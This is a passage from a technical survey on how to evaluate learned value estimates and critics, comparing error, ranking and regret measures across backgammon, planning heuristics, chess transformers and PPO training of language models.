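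If two errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $c$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-c)$. Suppose the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and one move is better than another by 0.02. If the errors are independent, the program ranks the better move higher 56% of the time. If their correlation is 0.99, it does so 92% of the time. The MSE is 0.01 in both cases.

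Shared errors do not cancel when a decision depends on the value estimate itself. TD-Gammon, for example, puts its value estimate into a formula to decide when to offer to double the stakes. The former world champion Bill Robertie found only two real weaknesses in its play: minor errors in doubling decisions and technical mistakes late in the game.

The large differences between states that inflate pooled correlations also dominate training on squared error. In the two-state example, the state averages account for 90% of the variance in the true values, so learning them can reduce a critic's squared error by up to nine times as much as learning to distinguish the steps within each state, even if the critic is only used to choose steps.

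One remedy is to train only on the kinds of comparisons the learned function will be used to make. In planning, a heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a greedy search uses the estimates only to decide which state to explore next. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, trained heuristics to rank states from the same problem, since a search never compares states from different problems. Planners solved more problems with these heuristics than with ones trained to predict the distance to the goal. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues that ranking is also easier to learn.

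But training on comparisons discards information. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting numerical rewards directly with fitting the differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt. Part of the reward may depend only on the prompt, in a way the model cannot represent. This part distorts a fit to the rewards but cancels in the differences, and Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases only the fit to differences leads to the right choices. But in a simulation without such a prompt effect, fitting the rewards led to better choices. Fitting the rewards has this advantage when the data rarely contain outputs of different quality for the same prompt, which leaves few useful differences to learn from.

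They also trained simple scorers on responses from a small language model to 800 prompts, using the scores of three existing reward models as the truth. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences lowered regret for all three reward models. With 512 responses per prompt, regret was 10% to 24% lower.

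## Choosing actions: when order matters more than size

A program that chooses greedily predicts the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. The only cost of an inaccurate prediction is then the regret, which is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the chosen one:

$$\text{regret}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\hat a), \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

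Suppose four possible next steps in a solution have true values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A predictor that swaps the last two still picks the best step and loses nothing, while one that swaps the first two loses 0.1. Both order five of the six pairs correctly.

### How much an error can cost

If no prediction is off by more than $e$, the predictor correctly orders any two actions whose true values differ by more than $2e$, as shown earlier. The regret of a single choice is therefore at most $2e$, or 0.1 for $e = 0.05$.

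Over a whole episode these losses add up. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound the total for predictions of $Q^*$, the action values of an optimal policy. Let $L$ be the largest loss, over all starting states, from always choosing greedily instead of optimally. In the state with this loss, the first choice costs at most $2e$ even if every later choice is perfect. The later choices are not perfect, but they lose at most $L$, discounted by one step. So $L \leq 2e + \gamma L$, which gives

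$$L \;\leq\; \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

For $e = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10. If the program instead predicts state values and looks one step ahead, the bound is $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.9. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return can be as high as 100, so a loss of 10 is a meaningful limit. But if the only reward is a 1 at the end, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless. When $\gamma = 1$, there is no finite bound.

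A program can lose 10 in return even when each of its predictions is off by just 0.05. Suppose it stays in one state forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, and can choose between an action that gives a reward of 0.1 and one that gives no reward. Always taking the first action gives a return of 0.1/0.01 = 10. Taking the second once and the first ever after gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the program predicts 9.95 for both actions, each prediction is off by 0.05, but because the predictions are tied, it could take the second action every time and get a return of 0.

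This requires the worst possible combination of errors at every step. A step in the proof by Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact loss instead:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(Q^*(s_t,a^*_t) - Q^*(s_t,\hat a_t)\big)\right]$$

The return lost by following the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ depends only on the states it visits and on the true value gap there between the best action and the chosen one. If the policy picks a worse action 5% of the time at every step, and loses 0.04 on average when it does, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the total expected discounted loss is 0.05 × 0.04/0.01 = 0.2.

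The bound is also hard to apply because computing $e$ requires the optimal values. Singh and Yee suggest replacing $e$ with $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the largest change that one exact round of one-step lookahead would make to the predicted state values. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the loss then rises to 990.

Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss can still be far from succeeding. If a reward of 1 is ten steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a policy that never reaches it loses only about 0.001.

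### The action gap

The action gap of a state is the difference in true value between its best and second-best actions. When the prediction errors are smaller than half the gap, the program picks the best action, and more accurate predictions would not change its choice. If the gap is tiny, the program may well pick the wrong action, but it loses little value by doing so.

Suppose there are two actions, and the gap between their values is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across states. With $e = 0.05$, a wrong choice is possible only where the gap is at most 0.1, which is 10% of states. The regret from a wrong choice there is at most 0.1, so the average regret per choice is at most 0.01. Halving $e$ halves both the share of states where a wrong choice is possible and the largest possible regret, so the bound on average regret falls by a factor of four, to 0.0025.

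Farahmand generalises this by assuming that the probability of a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^\zeta$. A larger $\zeta$ means fewer near-ties, and evenly spread gaps have $\zeta = 1$. Then

$$\text{average regret per choice} \;\leq\; c\,(2e)^{1+\zeta}$$

The total over an episode is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or by more if the greedy policy often reaches states that an optimal policy rarely visits. In the example with evenly spread gaps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1 instead of 10.

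Farahmand illustrates the effect with a random walk over 500 positions and a discount factor of 0.95. After $k$ rounds of value iteration, which repeatedly updates all values by one-step lookahead, the largest value error had fallen roughly in proportion to $0.95^k$ and the performance loss roughly in proportion to $0.95^{1.85k}$. At these rates, 50 rounds shrink the error to 8% of its initial size and the loss to under 1%.

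The advantage is smaller when one knows only an average error. For evenly spread gaps, Farahmand's bound is proportional to the 4/3 power of the error if the error is measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), and to the error itself if it is measured as mean absolute error (MAE). The proof covers only problems with two actions.

The gap can also serve as a training weight. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) trains a policy to pick the best action directly and weights each mistake by its action gap, much as gap-weighted pairwise accuracy weights each pair by its gap.

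### Absolute or squared error

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that MAE is a better guide to regret than MSE. They start from the fact that a choice can cost no more than the errors for the best action $a^*$ and the chosen action $\hat a$ combined:

$$\text{regret}(s) \;\leq\; \left|Q(s,a^*) - \hat Q(s,a^*)\right| + \left|\hat Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,\hat a)\right|$$

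Averaged over states, the right side is the MAE on the best actions plus the MAE on the chosen ones. An RMSE is never smaller than the MAE on the same data, so replacing the two MAEs with RMSEs gives a weaker bound. For example, if predictions are off by 0.5 in 1% of states and exact elsewhere, the MAE is 0.005 and the RMSE is 0.05.

A lower MAE still doesn't guarantee better choices, as predictor 1 in the earlier two-state example shows.

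Training on absolute error would be a mistake, because its minimum is at the median of the observed rewards and not at their mean. Ayoub and colleagues instead recommend the log-loss, which for a prediction $x$ and an observed reward $y$ between 0 and 1 is

$$-y\log x - (1-y)\log(1-x)$$

The expected log-loss, like expected squared error, is lowest when the prediction $x$ equals the mean reward. But the log-loss penalises an error of a given size more when the true mean is close to 0 or 1.

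One of their constructions shows how the choice of loss can change which function training selects. The training data contain 100 observations. A common situation always gives a reward of 0.995, while a rare one, with a probability of 1%, gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. Training selects either the correct function, which predicts 0.995 and 0.5 for the two situations, or a wrong one, which predicts 0.962 and 0. With a probability of about 18%, the data contain the rare situation exactly once, with a reward of 0. The correct function then has a squared error of 0.25 on that observation, while the wrong function has a total of 0.11 on the other 99, so squared error selects the wrong function. Under the log-loss, the wrong function's loss is 0.69 lower on the rare observation but 2.35 higher on the common ones, so training selects the correct function.

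For choices among $A$ actions, with $n$ training examples and a finite set $F$ of candidate functions that includes the true one, the regret after training on the log-loss is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-v^*)\,A\log|F|}{n}} + \frac{A\log|F|}{n}$$

where $v^*$ is the average reward of the best policy. If this policy almost always succeeds, the first term nearly vanishes, and ten times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth. With the first term alone, it would fall only to about a third. The exact bound has a constant of 136 in the second term, so it matters only for large datasets. With three actions, 100 candidate functions and a 5% chance of failure, it stays above 1 until there are about 3,100 examples, even if $v^*$ is 1.

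Ayoub and colleagues tested the losses on a simulated pendulum that a program must keep upright by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. The data came from random pushes, which usually let the pendulum fall after about six steps. They trained action values on up to 5,000 steps of this data, repeated this for 45 datasets, and counted how often the resulting policy failed to balance the pendulum for 3,000 steps. With a simpler set of input features, the log-loss and a version with several categories led to fewer failures than squared error. With a richer set, all three ended up about equal, though the log-loss needed the least data.

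This result supports the log-loss for tasks where near-perfect control is possible, but it comes from one small task. It also compares training losses by the policies they produce, so it does not directly test whether MAE or MSE better predicts regret.

### Backgammon

The backgammon program TD-Gammon and one of its predecessors both made large errors that mostly cancelled between similar positions. Tesauro (1991), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, estimated that the predecessor's predictions were accurate to within about 10%, although the best move and the alternatives usually differ by 1% or less in expected outcome. The best network had no built-in strategy, but it still won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program of the time, compared with the roughly 75% that human experts would have won.

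Tesauro compared the self-play network with networks trained on human experts' preferences in more than 15,000 positions. The best expert-trained network won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and lost its match against the self-play network 45% to 55%. The expert-trained networks had learned which moves to prefer, which is closer to choosing a move than predicting the winner is. But the two kinds of network had also learned from different positions. Tesauro suggests that imitating experts led networks into complex situations they could not handle, while self-play taught networks to handle the situations their own strategy produced.

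Backgammon players made a similar distinction between order and size when they used programs for analysis. A program can compare two moves by playing out the game thousands of times after each. Tesauro reports that experts trusted these results for choosing moves, even from programs of only intermediate strength, but trusted them less for deciding whether to double the stakes, because that decision depends on the estimated value itself.

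### Learned search heuristics

Garrett and colleagues made a more direct comparison in planning research by measuring prediction error, rank correlation and success for the same heuristics. They used four domains from a 2014 planning competition and trained on at most ten solved problems in each. One method fitted the distance to the goal by least squares, and the other learned to rank states from the same problem. Both methods produced linear functions of the same features, which were computed from an approximate plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The table also includes the original, untrained heuristic.

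| Domain | Heuristic | RMSE | Kendall's tau | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Original | 34.4 | 0.991 | 14 |
| | Fitted to distance | 3.8 | 0.997 | 15 |
| | Trained to rank | 418.8 | 0.9996 | 34 |
| Transport | Original | 126.2 | 0.846 | 5 |
| | Fitted to distance | 27.6 | 0.939 | 4 |
| | Trained to rank | 162.1 | 0.980 | 20 |
| Parking | Original | 6.1 | 0.953 | 0 |
| | Fitted to distance | 4.3 | 0.976 | 2 |
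| | Trained to rank | 18.3 | 0.992 | 8 |
| No-mystery | Original | 3.5 | 0.984 | 4 |
| | Fitted to distance | 1.6 | 0.990 | 2 |
| | Trained to rank | 39.4 | 0.997 | 2 |

In the first three domains, the heuristic with the highest error solved the most problems. Tau predicted the number of solved problems better than error did, but only roughly. Requiring all weights to be non-negative raised the number of solved transport problems from 20 to 31, while tau rose only from 0.9797 to 0.9798. On elevators, a simpler fitted heuristic had a slightly lower tau than the one in the table but solved 22 problems instead of 15.

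The no-mystery domain has many dead ends, states from which no plan reaches the goal. Garrett and colleagues suspect that failing to recognise a dead end often does more harm than misranking nearby states. They computed tau only on states along successful plans, so it could not measure this failure.

Any test restricted to states on a solution path can miss errors that mislead the search. A heuristic can predict the exact distance for every state on the path and still give a neighbouring state a lower estimate, as *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* therefore trains neural networks to rank each state on the path ahead of the neighbours that the search could explore instead.

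It also covers A* search. Greedy search uses only the predicted distance $h$ to the goal, while A* adds the cost $g$ of reaching a state and explores the state with the smallest $g + h$. The table gives the percentages of elevator problems and 60 × 60-cell maze problems solved within five seconds.

| Training of the heuristic | Elevators, greedy | Elevators, A* | Maze, greedy | Maze, A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
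| Fitted to distance | 76 | 36 | 34 | 32 |
| Ranks states on the path only | 79 | 75 | 36 | 35 |
| Also ranks neighbours by $h$ | 85 | 85 | 48 | 37 |
| Also ranks neighbours by $g + h$ | 92 | 91 | 42 | 49 |

The first two methods learn from the same states, so the difference between them is a fairer test of ranking against fitting. In greedy search that difference is only 2 or 3 points, and most of the improvement comes from including neighbouring states. Garrett and colleagues had also tried adding them, but with their linear heuristics this made the results slightly worse.

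The maze results also show that the right order for exploring states depends on the search algorithm. Suppose state X is 2 from the start and 9 from the goal, while state Y is 6 from the start and 4 from the goal. The sums are 11 and 10, so A* explores Y first. If a heuristic halves both distances to the goal, it still ranks Y as closer, but the sums become 6.5 and 8, and A* explores X first. A heuristic that only ranks distances correctly can therefore make A* explore states in the wrong order. This may explain why the heuristic trained for greedy search solved 48% of the mazes with greedy search but only 37% with A*.

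### Chess

A strong chess program can supply a value for every legal move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the probability of winning for about 15 billion moves from 10 million games. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these values, then used the networks to play chess without search by choosing the move with the highest prediction.

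The evaluation of the networks uses four metrics. Action accuracy is how often the network picks Stockfish's best move, which is top-1 accuracy within a position. Kendall's tau is computed over all legal moves in a position and is averaged over positions. Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the network finds every move of the solution. Elo measures playing strength, and a player with a 200-point lead can expect to score 76%.

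Tau is a poor measure of how well a network chooses moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, which form 435 pairs, but only 29 of these include the best move. A network that ranks the best move last and all others correctly has a tau of 0.87 and always plays the second-best move. A network that ranks the best move first and the others at random always plays the best move, but its tau averages only 0.07.

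Action accuracy avoids this problem but treats all wrong moves alike. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that matching Stockfish's exact move may not be a representative test when several moves are strong. The paper counts every checkmating move as correct.

In practice, action accuracy can still track playing strength well. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports action accuracies between 21% and 40% and Elo ratings between 1028 and 1521 for eight transformer-based players. Ranking the players by action accuracy gives the same order as Elo for 27 of the 28 pairs, and ranking them by puzzle accuracy does so for 23.

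Puzzle accuracy is less reliable for comparing different kinds of network. The table shows results from Ruoss and colleagues for their transformers and for two networks from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, all playing without search. Leela's policy network proposes moves, while its value network scores positions.

| Network | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |
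| Transformer, 136 million | 94.5% | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela policy network | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela value network | 95.9% | 2418 |

The policy network solves about as many puzzles as the smallest transformer but plays as well as the largest. Small differences in puzzle accuracy can also be misleading between models of the same family. In a later set of 64,746 games against different opponents, *CHSM8* (2026) rated the transformer with 136 million parameters at 2431 and the one with 270 million at 2418, a difference within the margin of error.

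Training can push the two measures in opposite directions. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) fine-tuned a strong Leela network in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of 18% against the original. Puzzles are positions with one winning move, so a network can get better at them while getting worse at the quieter positions that make up most of a game.

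In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it ranked the correct move second. These would count as near misses under a pairwise metric, but a greedy player still plays the wrong move.

### Learning only the order

If only the order matters, a program can learn scores for actions without predicting returns. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (Lin and Zhou, 2019) gives each action a score $\lambda_i$ and models the probability that action $i$ ranks above action $j$ as $\sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of choosing action $i$ is the product of its probabilities of ranking above each alternative. Training adjusts the scores to increase the expected return, and the trained policy takes the action with the highest score.

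These products do not generally add to 1. With three equally good actions, each has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Lin and Zhou therefore consider the method inconvenient for tasks where the best policy must choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. For such tasks they use the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting method is the same as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992 that makes actions more likely when high returns follow.

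Lin and Zhou wanted to reduce how much experience a program needs, but ranking alone did not solve that problem. They describe straightforward versions of both methods as still far from efficient, so they add a second stage that collects the most successful episodes and trains the policy to imitate them. The combination needed substantially less experience than leading value-based methods, but this result cannot be credited to ranking alone.

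### When order is not enough

Correctly ranked action values are enough for greedy choice because each $Q(s,a)$ is already an average over everything that might follow. With state values, if an action can lead to several states, the program must average the values of those states, and the average depends on the size of the values, not only on their order.

Suppose one action always leads to a state worth 0.36, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.81 or one worth 0.01. A predictor outputs the square root of each state's true value.

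| | Safe action | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| True values of the possible next states | 0.36 | 0.81 or 0.01 |
| True expected value | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Predicted values of the next states | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| Predicted expected value | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The predictor ranks all three states correctly, so its tau is 1 and its pairwise ranking accuracy is 100%. But an agent that relies on its predictions picks the safe action and loses 0.05. The only changes to the true values that preserve the right choice in every possible lottery are adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant, or doing both.

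When actions also earn immediate rewards, even multiplying all the state values by the same positive number can change which action the program picks. If one action gives a reward of 0.3 and leads to a state worth 0.5, and another gives no reward and leads to a state worth 0.9, their totals without discounting are 0.8 and 0.9, so the second is better. Halving the state values changes the totals to 0.55 and 0.45, and the program picks the first action.

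Looking further ahead creates the same need in games. A program that scores only the positions right after its own moves only needs to rank them correctly. TD-Gammon 2.0 also looked at the opponent's reply, which depends on a roll of the dice. There are 21 different rolls, so the value of a move is a weighted average of 21 numbers, and a distorted scale can change which move scores highest.

Chess involves no chance, and a search that assumes each side plays its best move only takes maxima and minima of the values, so any increasing transformation of the values leaves its choice unchanged. Monte Carlo tree search, which Leela uses, instead averages the values of the positions it reaches after each move. If half of its simulations after a move reach positions worth 0.81 and half reach positions worth 0.01, taking square roots of the values can reverse its choice, as in the lottery.

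Such searches account for much of the strength of modern programs. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's rating rose from 2,418 Elo with the value network alone to 2,858 with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network reached 1,658 Elo playing its preferred move without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Action accuracy without search does not measure whether the values used in such a search are on the right scale.

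## Critics in the training of language models

In PPO, the policy writes its own solutions, and the critic's predictions only affect how strongly the next update makes each step more or less likely. A critic can therefore still be useful in training even if choosing actions greedily by its predictions would work poorly. How much its errors harm training depends on a PPO setting called $\lambda$.

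### From predictions to advantages

Each round of training starts with the policy writing solutions to a batch of problems. A checker assigns the rewards, the critic predicts a value for every state along the way, and the program combines the two into an estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ for each step. It then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

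Moving the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ makes the step more likely. Training therefore makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. PPO makes several small updates per batch and stops pushing a step's probability once it has moved about 20% from its value before those updates.

The return $G_t$ could serve as the advantage on its own, but it is a noisy signal. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, nearly every solution pushes up all of its steps, good and bad alike. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$ reduces this noise without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all possible steps always add up to 1:

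$$\mathbb{E}_a\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The critic's prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ is the usual baseline in PPO.

The critic can also replace the return itself. The temporal-difference residual compares its predictions before and after a step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from step $t$ onward, with weights that shrink with distance:

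$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the sum is just the step's own residual. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to $G_t - \hat V(s_t)$.

In the failed divisor solution, the true values were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4.

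| Step | True advantage | Estimate, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorises correctly | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Forgets to add 1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Answers 6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the correct factorisation gets −0.5 because this solution failed. 80% of the solutions that start this way succeed, and in those the same step gets +0.5. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is correct. At $\lambda = 0$, the step gets +0.1 every time, so averaging over more samples doesn't correct the error.

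### What a critic's error does

Let $e_t$ be the critic's error in state $s_t$, that is, its prediction minus the true value. With $\gamma = 1$, the errors change the estimated advantage by

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\left(e_{t+1} + \lambda e_{t+2} + \lambda^2 e_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

The first term is the critic's error on the state before the step. All possible next steps share it, so it acts like any other baseline and averages out. The other terms are the critic's errors on the states that follow. These can differ between steps, so the update favours steps whose results the critic overrates. This bias disappears only at $\lambda = 1$.

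At $\lambda = 1$, then, a critic's error only adds noise. If the size of the gradient is unrelated to the return, the noise at a step is proportional to the critic's mean squared error against single returns, which is $e_t^2$ plus the noise floor described earlier. At a success probability of 0.5, an error of 0.1 raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.26, so training needs about 4% more samples for the same precision. A step's advantage does not depend on the predicted value of the state it leads to, so a critic that ranks the possible next steps in reverse order does not push the policy in the wrong direction on average.

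At $\lambda = 0$, the policy learns to prefer the next steps that the critic rates highest. As in greedy choice, the critic's errors therefore do harm only if they differ between candidate steps.

As with the Bellman error, a constant offset $c$ cancels in every residual except the last. The advantage of a step $n$ steps before the last changes by $-c\lambda^n$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the step that ends the solution is affected. If the critic is 0.1 too high everywhere, that step's advantage is 0.1 too low, which encourages the policy to keep writing. At $\lambda = 1$, every advantage changes by the same amount. Kazemnejad and colleagues subtract the average advantage of each batch, which removes this change.

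| Part of the critic's error | Effect at λ = 1 | Effect at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset in all states | Noise, unless the program subtracts the average advantage | None, except at the last step |
| Shared by all states of a problem | Noise | None, except at the last step |
| Specific to the result of one step | Noise | Bias |

MSE is therefore the natural metric for a critic at $\lambda = 1$, or explained variance if the program subtracts the average advantage. At $\lambda = 0$, within-state metrics are more informative. These results are exact for the plain gradient but approximate for PPO, because PPO's limit on probability changes depends on the sign of the advantage.

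Language model training often uses $\lambda = 1$. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. Even 0.95 is low when every token counts as a step, because the final residual then has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end. The rest of that advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

### Good explained variance, poor choice of steps

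The PPO critics in *VinePPO* had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that they were well trained. For a harder test of a 7-billion-parameter model's critic, they sampled five possible next steps from the same state in a competition maths problem and estimated the value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic ranked the best step first about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Averaging nine fresh continuations identified the best step far more often, so the task was feasible.

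Both results can hold because explained variance pools states from many problems. A critic can score well by recognising which problems are easy. Critic X in the earlier example did this, although it gave every step in a problem the same value. Values usually differ much less between possible next steps than between problems, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the probability of success.

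A critic may also lower its value too late after a mistake. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the PPO critic of a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether its finished answers were correct. On 100 very hard maths problems, the critic's value at the last token had an AUC of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.141, compared with 0.237 for always predicting the model's average accuracy. In the middle of a solution, however, the value fell only some time after the model's error, when the model reached a contradiction. This observation comes from reading individual solutions, but it would explain the results in *VinePPO*. Late states raise the explained variance, while a test of next steps depends on detecting errors before their consequences are visible.

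VinePPO replaces the critic with these averages and uses the change from one average to the next as the advantage. It produced more accurate policies than PPO for both models and both datasets tested. The 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model did so in 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time.

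However, the two methods differ in more than the accuracy of their values. PPO ran at $\lambda = 1$, so its advantages included random variation from the rest of the solution, while VinePPO's one-step advantages did not. If the success probability is 0.5 before and after a step, PPO's advantage has a variance of 0.25 even with a perfect critic. VinePPO's advantage, as the difference between two nine-sample averages, has a variance of only 2 × 0.25/9 = 0.056. VinePPO's advantages can therefore be less noisy than those from a perfect critic at $\lambda = 1$.

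A second experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret because it varied only the noise in the values. It used one, three or nine continuations per state to train the smaller model. The average over continuations is unbiased however many are used, so adding more only reduces the noise. Accuracy improved with each increase, so less noisy values do improve the policy, at least when the advantage is a one-step difference.

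### A critic that reasons first

Sampling nine continuations from every step takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have tried to improve the critic itself. Shan and colleagues developed GenAC (generative actor-critic), whose critic reasons in words before giving a score. They compared it with conventional critics, which output a number directly. The reasoning critics improved with size, whereas conventional critics with 14 billion parameters were about as inaccurate as ones with 0.6 billion. The conventional critics' errors also varied considerably between training runs.

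| | Conventional critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Top-1 accuracy, 2 candidates | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Top-1 accuracy, 4 candidates | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy, 8 candidates | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Trained policy, average of six maths benchmarks | 50.4% | 51.9% |

Random guessing among eight candidates would pick the best one 12.5% of the time. Even a perfect critic would miss some of the best candidates in this test, because the reference values come from only 32 continuations and can easily be off by several percentage points.

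The reasoning critic's MSE advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. On the 2024 AIME exam, its MSE was 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the conventional critic. This could matter during training, because the policy moves away from the one the critic first learned about.

A model with strong general ability is not necessarily a good critic. Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter policy was to finish a partial solution correctly. GPT-5's estimates had an MSE of 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. The researchers attribute the large error to GPT-5's lack of knowledge about the policy. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's results had an MSE of 0.051.

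The effect on the trained policy is less certain than the improvement in the critic. The reasoning critic's lead of 1.5 points comes from comparing one run with each critic. Two more runs with the conventional critic reached 51.2% and 50.9%, which brings its average to about 50.9% and reduces the lead to about 1 point. The reasoning critic has only one run, and it needs about twice as much computation per update.

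In theory, the gain should be small because these experiments used $\lambda = 1$. If the returns contribute a variance of 0.10, lowering the MSE from 0.067 to 0.053 reduces the average squared advantage from 0.167 to 0.153. This helps about as much as having 9% more data. The update does not directly use the better ranking of candidate steps.

### A critic that sees other attempts

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, give the critic information that the policy doesn't have. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. When the critic evaluates one, it also receives two of the others, normally one labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. If all the other attempts failed, it receives two of them and the correct answer. The solution under evaluation is never among the examples, so the prediction remains a valid baseline.

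The extra attempts make it easier for the critic to estimate the policy's chance of success from a given state, because the critic no longer has to infer from the problem alone what a correct solution looks like. They do not change that chance, which is the value the critic has to predict, because the policy writes the rest of the solution without access to them.

Liang and colleagues compared the critics of two 8-billion-parameter policies after training, with reference values from 256 continuations.

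| | Standard PPO critic | Critic that sees other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MSE near the end of a solution | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Success ranked above failure, near the end | 78% | 94% |
| Top-1 accuracy near the end (0% = chance) | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation of step-by-step changes | near 0 | about 0.2 |

The top-1 test compares states from different solutions to the same problem, not possible next steps from one state, so its results are not comparable with those in *VinePPO*. Near the end of a solution, the critic can also check the answer against the one in the correct example. The last row is a stricter test of whether the critic detects good and bad steps, and a correlation of 0.2 is still low.

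The policies improved as well. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 47.9% to 51.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.5% to 50.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the critic was given only the correct answer, without other attempts, accuracy reached 48.5% and 45.6%, so checking answers accounts for only part of the gain.

Liang and colleagues also tried much smaller critics, which allows a rough comparison of explained variance with the accuracy of the trained policy.

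| Policy | Critic | Explained variance | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Standard, 4 billion | 0.446 | 43.5% |
| 4 billion | Sees other attempts, 0.6 billion | 0.655 | 47.8% |
| 4 billion | Sees other attempts, 4 billion | 0.692 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion | Standard, 8 billion | 0.564 | 47.9% |
| 8 billion | Sees other attempts, 1.7 billion | 0.632 | 49.9% |
| 8 billion | Sees other attempts, 8 billion | 0.659 | 51.6% |

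For each policy, higher explained variance goes with higher accuracy. This fits the theory for $\lambda = 1$, the value used in these experiments. But there are only three critics per policy, and each critic's explained variance is measured on solutions by the policy it helped to train. A better policy may write solutions whose outcomes are easier to predict, so higher accuracy could partly explain the higher explained variance.

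### A critic that adds up changes

Tracking-value PPO (TPPO) targets the changes in value from one token to the next. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that standard critics predict these changes poorly. They estimated values at nine points in each solution from 128 continuations and checked whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall. The PPO critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, a false claim cut the probability of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

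Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. A token is evidence about the outcome, and it changes the log-odds of success by

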